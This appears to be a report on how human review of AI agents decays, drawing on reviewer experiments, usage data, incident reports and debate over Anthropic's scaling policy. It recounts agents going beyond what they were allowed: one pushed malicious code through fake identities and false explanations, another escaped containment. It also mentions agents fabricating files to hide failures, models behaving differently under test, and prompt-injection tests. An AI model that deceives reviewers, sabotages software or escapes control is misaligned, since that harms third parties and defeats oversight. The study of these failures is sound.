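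Another irony applies directly to reviewing AI agents. When a computer makes decisions because it is faster or better at them than people, a reviewer cannot easily check those decisions as they happen and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of experienced software developers who rely too heavily on an agent to write code in a programming language they do not know well. These developers never had the particular skill needed to check the work.

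### Do doctors lose skill when they work with AI?

The best-known recent evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Many clinics now use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done *without* AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a relative drop of about a fifth.

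The result is worrying, but the study did not assign examinations to AI at random. If doctors used AI for the patients they thought most likely to have growths, the unassisted group would have contained fewer growths to find. The season or other changes at the centres could also have contributed. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no loss of skill in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after it was taken away, with three of them getting better and three getting worse.

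The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when they were tested, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. They mention a study in which doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when they used AI. This might become a habit that carries over to unassisted work. But a doctor who uses AI every week would never get the chance to recover, so a temporary effect could still harm patients for years.

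The Norwegian trial is also a weak test for experienced doctors. AI did not raise their detection rate while they had it, so they may not have relied on it much. The results are also compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as big as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues cite a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection held up after AI arrived. But that study lasted three years, so the doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

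None of these studies shows whether doctors became less able to recognise a growth, looked less carefully, or required more evidence before acting. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then show all of them the same recordings and count both misses and false alarms.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

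The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it calculated that a collision was imminent, it was too late to avoid one within its braking limits. Uber had designed the software to leave emergency braking to the operator.

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, and the operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

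The investigators gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. The company had not properly assessed the risks, had no adequate way to counter automation complacency, and did not supervise its operators effectively. Some months earlier it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, so there was no colleague who could have noticed that the operator was not watching the road.

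One crash cannot show how much complacency contributed, since people also look at their phones in ordinary cars. Uber's failure to supervise its operators is clearer because, according to the investigators, it rarely reviewed the recordings from the in-car camera that faced the operator. It could have used them to measure how often operators watched the road on trips when nothing went wrong.

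## What has been measured when people review AI agents?

Several groups have measured how well people review AI agents, usually by showing reviewers actions known to be harmful and counting how many they stop. Most of the results date from 2026, and they vary widely.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the largest experiment in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

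The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, the one that now replaces prompts by default on several of its plans, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that it allowed. The rest of the table follows from those figures:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
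| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People and the check tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If the two had failed independently, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the check, not 6. A gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. The most likely reason is that some commands were harder than others for both the software and people to recognise as harmful.

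An organisation that has a person review what an automated check lets through should therefore expect the person to catch little more. Here the person would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. The person's catch rate on the dangerous commands the check missed is 5%, rather than 13.6%. It might be even lower in practice, because dangerous commands would be rarer and the reviewer would know that the commands had already been screened.

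Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so we can't fully tell whether they approved the dangerous ones because they were reluctant to reject anything or because they weren't paying attention. But even a reluctant reviewer should stop an obviously dangerous command. If the commands were as clearly dangerous as Anthropic describes, most of the testers who approved them probably hadn't read them.

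### Would the result hold elsewhere?

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people approve prompts with little scrutiny after many routine ones. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and Anthropic has not said whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If the swap came at about the same time in every session, testers who click without reading would have got through more prompts by then, and the late group would contain more of them. That would lower the group's catch rate even if no tester became less careful during the session.

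The vendor could settle this by choosing the prompt number at random before each session, then comparing early and late swaps only among testers whose sessions ran long enough to include a late swap. The size of the late group also affects how precisely its refusal rate can be estimated. If 3 of 60 people refused the command, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

Even if fatigue explains the whole decline, it does not explain most of the misses, because testers missed about 83% of the commands early in the session. They may have picked up the habit in everyday work with similar tools. Many real sessions probably never reach 50 prompts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that users give about four instructions in a typical session and that an average of ten actions follow each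 one. Of those roughly 40 actions, some, such as reading a file, need no approval.

The testers also had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs and a wrecked test environment wouldn't have harmed them. On the other hand, they may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Researchers could test how much this setting mattered by repeating the swap in developers' own projects, with consent in advance and the dangerous command disabled. A much higher catch rate there would mean that the original experiment had mostly measured indifference to somebody else's files.

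Finally, Anthropic used the result to justify a product change. The numbers may still be right, but a check does best on the kinds of danger its designers had in mind. Anthropic reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which agents overstepped their instructions. Outside researchers could choose new commands without seeing the check's rules and publish every response, including how often people and the check stopped harmless commands.

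A modest bias in the choice of commands would not close a gap between 14% and 89%. The human figure needs replication more urgently, because people have done much better in other experiments.

### Experiments with more frequent danger

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers each approved or refused 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless in isolation. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can see the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

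Four groups of 20 people saw different amounts of information. The last column is d′, a measure of how well people tell harmful items from harmless ones, calculated here from the two rates.

| What the reviewer saw | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Median time (seconds) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 | 1.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 | 1.4 |
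| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 68% | 13% | 39 | 1.6 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 76% | 14% | 33 | 1.8 |

People with more information became somewhat more likely to refuse requests, but they also got better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. This supports *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, in which 31 of the 290 reports involved prompts with too little information for users to judge the action. The benefit of rearranging the facts is less certain. After adjustment, the last display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the plain log, but the plausible range runs from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase.

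Even the best display would be hard to use day to day. If 3 in 1,000 prompts were dangerous, a reviewer with these rates would stop about 2 of them, wrongly refuse about 140 harmless ones and spend over nine hours reviewing the full set. Few people would keep that up, and as they learned how rare the danger was, they would probably need stronger evidence before refusing a prompt.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

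The group with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the model. Yan's counts imply rates of about 40% for the group with rules, 60% for the group approving each action, and 54% for the model. People approving each action did at least as well as automated review here, unlike in Anthropic's experiment.

The rules failed mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules instead of deciding in advance, so most of the overreach came back to them as prompts. In this group, 148 actions beyond the user's request went ahead, and a person had approved 133 of them. People in this group approved such actions more often than those in the other groups, perhaps because they assumed their rules were already protecting them. Some may also have been happy with an action they hadn't requested, which Yan's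 measure counts as a failure.

The two experiments differ from Anthropic's in ways that earlier research on attention suggests would matter. Between 39% and 50% of their requests were harmful, compared with one command in a whole coding session in Anthropic's, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Their participants also had little to do except judge requests, whereas Anthropic's testers had code to write. Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency only in people who had other tasks. But the participants and the kinds of harm differed as well. To separate the causes, researchers would have to show the same prompts to similar people while varying how many are harmful and whether the reviewers have other work.

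### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Anthropic reports that, in real use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of the plans the agent presents. These users are evidently willing to refuse plans, so the high approval rate for permission prompts does not come from a general reluctance to say no.

The contrast does not prove that people review plans well. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and plans are probably wrong far more often than commands are dangerous. Users also have more of a stake in the plan. In the analysis of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic attributes about 70% of planning decisions to the user, but only 20% of decisions about how to carry out the work. A person who has left the choice of commands to the agent has no particular expectation to compare a command with. Testing whether people catch more flaws in plans would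 require inserting known flaws into both plans and commands and counting how many of each reviewers catch.

Many commands never reach a reviewer. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have rules nearly as broad. 62% of users had at some time switched the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

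A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. If dangerous actions are equally common in all sessions, users who stop 13.6% of the ones they see would stop at most about 10% of the total (0.75 × 13.6%). The standing rules would reduce that further.

### Do experienced users supervise less, or differently?

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that, in Anthropic's early-2026 study of agent autonomy, new users gave full automatic approval in 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The agents' longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

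Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does after one instruction. Resilient Cyber shares Anthropic's view that users have changed their strategy, and calls the change deliberate rather than reckless. The Decoder is more sceptical, noting that experienced users grant much more freedom without intervening much more often.

The length of the turns gives the sceptical reading some support. In Anthropic's later analysis, an instruction from a novice led to about 5 actions, and one from an expert to about 12. Those labels describe skill at the task, not time spent with the tool, so applying the figures to new and experienced users is only an illustration. If they did apply, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users about 0.75 times, so the rate per action would have fallen even as the rate per turn nearly doubled.

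With the prompts off, people who used to refuse actions at the prompt have to interrupt instead, so interruptions can rise even if total objections do not. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed and surveyed gave less flattering reasons for approving, including time pressure, fatigue and too much information.

Still, experienced users may well interrupt at better moments. Researchers could test this by sampling sessions in which the agent began to do something harmful and comparing how often new and experienced users stopped it before it caused damage.

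### Watching the agent and checking its finished work

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* tested live monitoring in a 2025 experiment. People completed eight web tasks themselves and oversaw Operator, a web-browsing agent, on eight others. Some websites used manipulative designs. Letting the playback continue counted as approval, so anyone who stopped paying attention approved everything the agent did. Hossain and colleagues report that overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

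The most detailed evidence on how people review finished work comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), which began with interviews of 12 regular AI users. Several said they had noticed their own carelessness only after something went visibly wrong. One remembered being "snapped" out of it when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks the code was correct, in two it failed an automatic test, and in two it had a silent defect, an error that the test did not reveal. For example, one billing program ignored refunds. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that code could pass the test and still be wrong.

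Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each review got:

| Outcome | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory test | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Examined a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
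| Fixed it after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed it another way | 2 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the person never produced any evidence of the defect. Most of them did extra checks, since participants went beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, but they checked the wrong things. In the billing program, for example, testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the error immediately, while testing a cancelled charge would reveal nothing. An organisation that responds by requiring more checks could easily get more that miss the defect.

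In 79% of the failures, reviewers rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't, but part of the difference is the time it takes to make a repair. Success rose with programming skill: beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which makes it less likely that people will learn to supervise agents simply by using them.

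After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. Their success rate then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks became better targeted but not more frequent. Practice could account for some of the gain, since no comparison group went without the feedback.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more attentive, though perhaps only until they saw a correct task. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, however, the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, and overall success rates were almost the same before and after the visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

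Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows why experts also struggle with silent errors. Besides the agent that used one fly to represent a group, they describe one that had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher could check this quickly because a fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines on a graph did not rise and fall in turn, something had gone wrong.

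That test catches gross mistakes but can miss a subtler one. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. If an agent passes data between them without adjusting, every label shifts by one video frame and describes the wrong moment. The program still runs without errors, and the graph looks right. Fieldwork of this kind cannot show how often such errors get through, but it does show that a reviewer may need to know in advance which mistake to look for.

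### A malicious change that people refused

Human review sometimes works even against an agent that is trying to defeat it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity exercise, with internet access and some of the model developers' safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

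According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the malicious code and warned the maintainer. The agent altered the code, claimed that the suspicious part was left over from private testing, and used a second account to support the first. Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his own judgement. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that he had been right.

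The circumstances favoured the reviewers. The request came from a stranger rather than a tool that had been right hundreds of times that week, and nobody needed a decision within seconds. Demir could also test the code instead of relying on the agent's description of it. Without that test, two confident accounts might have overcome the student's doubts.

One success isn't enough to estimate how often reviewers catch such changes. If another maintainer had accepted a similar change, it might have gone unnoticed and never been reported.

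AISI's own oversight was slower. It had no monitoring designed to watch these runs in real time. The agents' unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when a general security alert picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

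## How is human review of AI agents likely to degrade with routine use?

No one has followed reviewers of AI agents for several years, because agents have not been in wide use for that long. The *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), dates the sharp rise in agent deployment to 2025. Forecasts of how review will degrade must therefore be inferred from short experiments with agents and longer studies of other oversight controls.

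### A forecast, from hours to years

The likely changes are listed here with the fastest first.

| Time scale | Likely change | Mechanism | Observable sign | Seen with AI agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A session | Reviewers catch fewer dangerous actions | Habit, tiredness, and a stricter cut-off once danger proves rare | Less time per prompt while approvals stay level; fewer requests for more information when stakes rise | Probably |
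| Weeks | Standing permissions widen | Each new rule saves time, and nothing prompts anyone to remove it | A smaller share of actions reaches a person | Yes |
| Months | Teams reset what counts as an incident | Normalization of deviance | A team reports an event in spring and ignores the same event in autumn | Argued, not measured |
| Months to years | Reviewers lose skill | Too little practice at the underlying work | Worse results when they do the work without the agent | Not measured in reviewers |
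| Years | Budgets for review shrink until an accident restores them | The capability trap | Fewer reviewer hours per thousand agent actions | No |

The decline within a session is probably the easiest to reverse, because rest should help. But it is not the main problem, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

Permissions stay in place until someone removes them, so small additions accumulate. Suppose a developer never deletes a rule and each week adds rules that remove 5% of the remaining prompts. After six months, only about a quarter of the original prompts remain, although no single rule looked reckless. The usage data from Claude Code fit this pattern. Broad rules are spreading, and experienced users approve everything automatically about twice as often as new ones. Part of that gap may be a selection effect, because people who distrust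 agents presumably give up long before their 750th session. Following the same users from their first session would show how much each one changes.

Fewer prompts can also mean better protection. In July 2026 a member of the Claude Code team said that almost everyone at Anthropic uses auto mode, an automated check that replaces most prompts. If the check catches more than people did, the organisation is safer, but fewer people are able to notice if the check stops working. Bengio and colleagues warn that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, even in safety evaluations, and that people may struggle to verify that oversight.

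Nobody seems to have measured whether teams that use agents change what they count as an incident over time. A team could find out by keeping its earliest incident reports, removing the dates, and asking the same people a year later which of the incidents they would report. If they dismiss incidents they once reported, and no test has shown those incidents to be harmless, their standard has slipped.

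The evidence that reviewers of agents lose skill is weak. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither finding is a measure of how well people spot errors.

The prediction about budgets is the most speculative. It is based on what happened to NASA's safety staff and to maintenance programmes in industry. Still, there is reason to expect cuts, because when reviewers catch fewer problems, managers hear about fewer, and review can seem less necessary. Suppose an agent attempts 10 harmful actions a month, and managers hear only about the ones that reviewers stop. With a catch rate of 60%, they hear about 6. If the catch rate falls to 20%, they hear about 2. The problem appears to have shrunk by two-thirds, but the number of harmful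 actions that get through has doubled from 4 to 8. If managers respond by cutting reviewers' hours, they will probably see even fewer reports, until one of the unnoticed actions does obvious damage.

### How far does the comparison with older controls hold?

Much of what weakens oversight in organisations also applies to human review of AI agents. Dangerous actions are rare, approval prompts are repetitive, and developers have deadlines, as space shuttle managers did. The person reviewing an agent's work is often also the person who wants it finished, so the reviewer is directly under pressure to produce.

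Reviewers also depend on the agent's account of what it did, much as NASA's senior officials depended on the project engineers. Agents' accounts can be less trustworthy than the engineers' were. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they could not reach.

Speed and volume make matters worse. NASA's reviewers had time between flights, but a person supervising AI agents may have only seconds between requests. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists, among other failures, oversight that becomes saturated faster than people can intervene. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers with the best display took a median of 33 seconds per request. Suppose one person supervises five agents, each asking for approval every 30 seconds. At that pace, reviewing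 one minute's ten requests would take five and a half minutes. Even a conscientious supervisor would have to approve more than four in five requests unread or leave the agents waiting.

Developers may also replace a model before reviewers have checked enough of its actions to judge how safe it is. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions are dangerous, a team needs to check about 3,000 without finding a dangerous one. At 20 thorough checks per working day, that takes about seven months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (2026) describes the same difficulty with the company's research on biological risks, where more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. Reviewers may still trust the new model because they trusted the old one. It may well deserve that trust, but newer models are not safer in every respect. Mitchell and colleagues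 cite a finding that training for better reasoning made models more likely to make up tools or misreport what a tool returned.

In other ways, agents are much easier to oversee than a space shuttle. An organisation can log every command an agent runs, measure how its reviewers perform, and repeat a task hundreds of times in a copy of its systems, whereas NASA could not repeat a launch with one thing changed. The organisation could therefore detect the kind of decay that NASA's investigators had to reconstruct after people had died. Logs are a more reliable record of an agent's actions than of its reasons, because its written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour. Testing is also limited, because some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

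Models may also be getting more reliable, which would justify some of the reduced checking. Anthropic commissioned a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's newest models running auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.4%. But the attempts used only 72 scenarios, and if repeats of a scenario always turn out the same way, the rate could be as high as 4%. Real attackers can also look for methods the testers did not try.

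### When approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues propose that poor review could also make the agents themselves harder to review, through a feedback loop:

1. Tired reviewers approve plans quickly, for example because the explanation reads well.
2. The developer treats those approvals as successes when it trains the next version.
3. Training then favours whatever gets approved, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
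4. Reviewers look even less closely at this kind of output, and approve it faster.

This can happen without any developer intending it. The developer wants correct actions that someone has properly checked but measures approval, so the problem can arise whenever reviewers approve actions that are wrong or haven't been properly checked.

When a model is trained on reviewers' decisions, reviewer fatigue can weaken the reward for sound plans. Suppose, hypothetically, that alert reviewers approve 95% of sound plans and 30% of flawed ones. A sound plan is then 65 percentage points more likely to be approved than a flawed one. If tired reviewers approve 88% of sound plans and 80% of flawed ones, the difference is only 8 points. If confident wording raises approval by 10 points, training on the tired reviewers' decisions rewards confident wording more than soundness.

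The evidence is strongest for the first step, since the tester experiment and practitioners' reports suggest that people approve with less care over time. The second step is less certain. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how often users disapprove, but Mitchell and colleagues do not show that any company trains its models on permission approvals. Coding agents also learn a good deal from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs correctly, which tired reviewers do not affect.

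The evidence for the third step comes from chatbots. People prefer and trust models that flatter them, and give favourable ratings to some conversations that leave their beliefs less accurate. A model trained to please such users could plausibly learn to flatter, but it is an open question whether the same happens with agents' plans.

The fourth step has some support, because people mistake fluent prose and citations for signs of accuracy. But easy-to-read output does not necessarily weaken oversight. Reviewers spent less time on Hossain and colleagues' rearranged display than on the plain log, and caught at least as many unsafe requests.

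Nobody has observed the whole loop. Researchers could look for it by giving successive versions of an agent the same tasks and measuring how often tired reviewers approve the plans and how often the plans are right. If the loop exists, approval should rise faster than correctness, and only in agents trained on approvals.

Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, feedback on failures seemed to help people fix silent defects, but experience with agents did not. People may therefore adapt if they find out what they missed, but they seldom find out in routine use.

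Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations can be wrong, can lead a reviewer to settle on an opinion too early, and don't help a reviewer who has been approving requests all day.

Others expect better-aligned models to make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such models, and that training on people's preferences cannot produce them if people prefer output that lowers their guard. They add that developers are turning to feedback from AI models, which makes human feedback a less dependable corrective. That is a fair reply, but it also weakens their own argument, because approvals from tired reviewers do less damage in training if human approvals matter less there.

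### Are AI companies normalizing known failures?

The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in 2025 that AI companies already show the normalization of deviance. In passages that Willison (2025) quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Rehberger says companies know a model will not consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker can influence what it reads, but still let its output trigger consequential actions. Because this usually goes well, they relax their guard or drop human oversight, and mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

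This resembles Vaughan's account in that people know about the weakness and tolerate it while nothing bad happens. But a company can also relax a limit because it has found a better safeguard. Supporting Rehberger's claim would require checking what evidence a company relied on each time it gave agents more freedom. A lack of incidents would support the claim, while deliberate attempts to break the system would count against it. Anthropic's move to auto mode is a poor example of normalization because the company published attack tests and a comparison with human reviewers. Companies that give agents more freedom without such tests are much better examples.

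Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within the year in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (2026). Many people, including Willison, give these agents almost unlimited access to their computers and feel reassured each time nothing goes wrong. The worst case would be a prompt injection that spreads between computers by adding itself to the software packages that each victim publishes.

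In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its closed test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Willison calls this an accidental cyberattack. It was a serious failure of containment, but not the spreading attack that Willison had predicted. In August Willison still considered the prediction open and hoped to be proved wrong by the end of the year. Willison welcomed Anthropic's test results but wanted independent confirmation, and doubted that auto mode could stop an agent from following ordinary-looking setup instructions from a malicious package.

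Willison admits to making a similar prediction every six months, and it has not yet come true. This is weak evidence against it. If the chance of such an attack were 20% in each half-year, there would still be a 41% chance of four half-years without one. If the chance were 5%, that figure would be 81%. The absence of an attack therefore favours the lower estimate by about two to one. That should make Willison somewhat less worried, but it is far too weak to reassure someone who gives an agent access to everything.

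### Anthropic's pause commitment

A company can also relax a control on its own conduct. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. The policy committed the company to pause training or deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a version that has no such commitment. Some future safeguards, such as protecting models against theft by foreign states, became recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place, and that a clause in the old policy had let it relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them.

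Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this had happened before. Many people had earlier gained the impression that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and it later did. Mowshowitz also quotes Oliver Habryka, who reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

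There was an earlier sign of slippage in the policy's safety levels, each of which specified a set of safeguards. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that in 2023 Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Anthropic activated level 3 safeguards in May 2025, but in February 2026 it still described the higher levels as largely undefined.

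*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which prominent scientists and technologists signed in November 2026, accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February revision, which the company announced and explained publicly.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. Its capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it cannot show that the risk is low, but longer studies have not shown that the risk is high. Governments have acted slowly, and one company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, calls it mainly a correction of design flaws and says rigid commitments can force a company into measures that do little for safety. Williams and Freund add that the old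 policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since the declaration could trigger a pause.

Anthropic changed the rule deliberately and did not claim that a run of safe releases had shown the danger to be smaller, so this is not normalization of deviance in Vaughan's sense. It is closer to Rasmussen's model of drift, because competition and cost played a larger part. However, there is a troubling parallel with Challenger, where missing evidence counted in favour of the launch. Anthropic turned on its level 3 safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out the danger. Under the new policy, it is no longer committed to stopping when it has similar doubt about a more capable model.

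Whether later changes tighten or loosen the rules would help to distinguish revision from erosion. Anthropic issued three more versions by 26 May 2026, each with its changes marked, so outsiders can count how many commitments became stricter and how many became looser. A company learning from experience should sometimes tighten its rules, even when that is expensive. Another test is whether the new controls ever change a decision. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports and a list of safety goals, but it sets and grades the goals itself and requires outside review of the reports only in limited circumstances. If a report delayed a profitable release, that would be good evidence that the new controls work.

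Mowshowitz promised in advance to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This counts against the view that the company would never hold back once the commitment was gone. But the announcement concerned only general release, whereas the old commitment also covered training, and the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic stated its conditions for resuming releases and kept to them after a competitor released a better model.

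## Does rotating reviewers slow the decay?

If people check less carefully as a task becomes familiar, an obvious remedy is to change who does it, or to interrupt it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks for people who oversee AI agents, but report no test of these measures with agents. "Rotation" can mean at least three things, and they address different kinds of decay:

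| Practice | Decay it might slow | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short breaks or changes of task within a shift | A catch rate that falls through tiredness or drifting attention | Laboratory experiments |
| Moving reviewers between teams or systems | A standard that has shifted within one team | No direct test |
| Replacing whoever reviews a particular party after a fixed term | A shifted standard, and closeness to the people under review | Field studies of inspectors and auditors |

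Rotating reviewers doesn't restore coverage, because a new reviewer still doesn't see the actions that a standing permission lets through. It also doesn't preserve skill unless reviewers spend some of their time doing the underlying work.

### Breaks and changes of task

Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, had 266 students watch small ovals flash on a screen and press a key whenever one appeared slightly further from the centre than usual. After nearly two minutes, one group rested for about the same length of time, a second switched to watching for a rare letter, and a third carried on. All three groups then did one more block of the original task. The sensitivity measure runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination.

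| During the interruption | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Slowing of responses (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.915 | 0.931 | 18 |
| Watching for letters | 0.910 | 0.886 | 33 |
| No break | 0.908 | 0.883 | 70 |

Resting improved performance by about 0.04 compared with carrying on, slightly less than half the standard deviation between individuals. Switching to another watching task did not improve sensitivity. In a second experiment with 521 students, performance was again best after rest and worst without a break.

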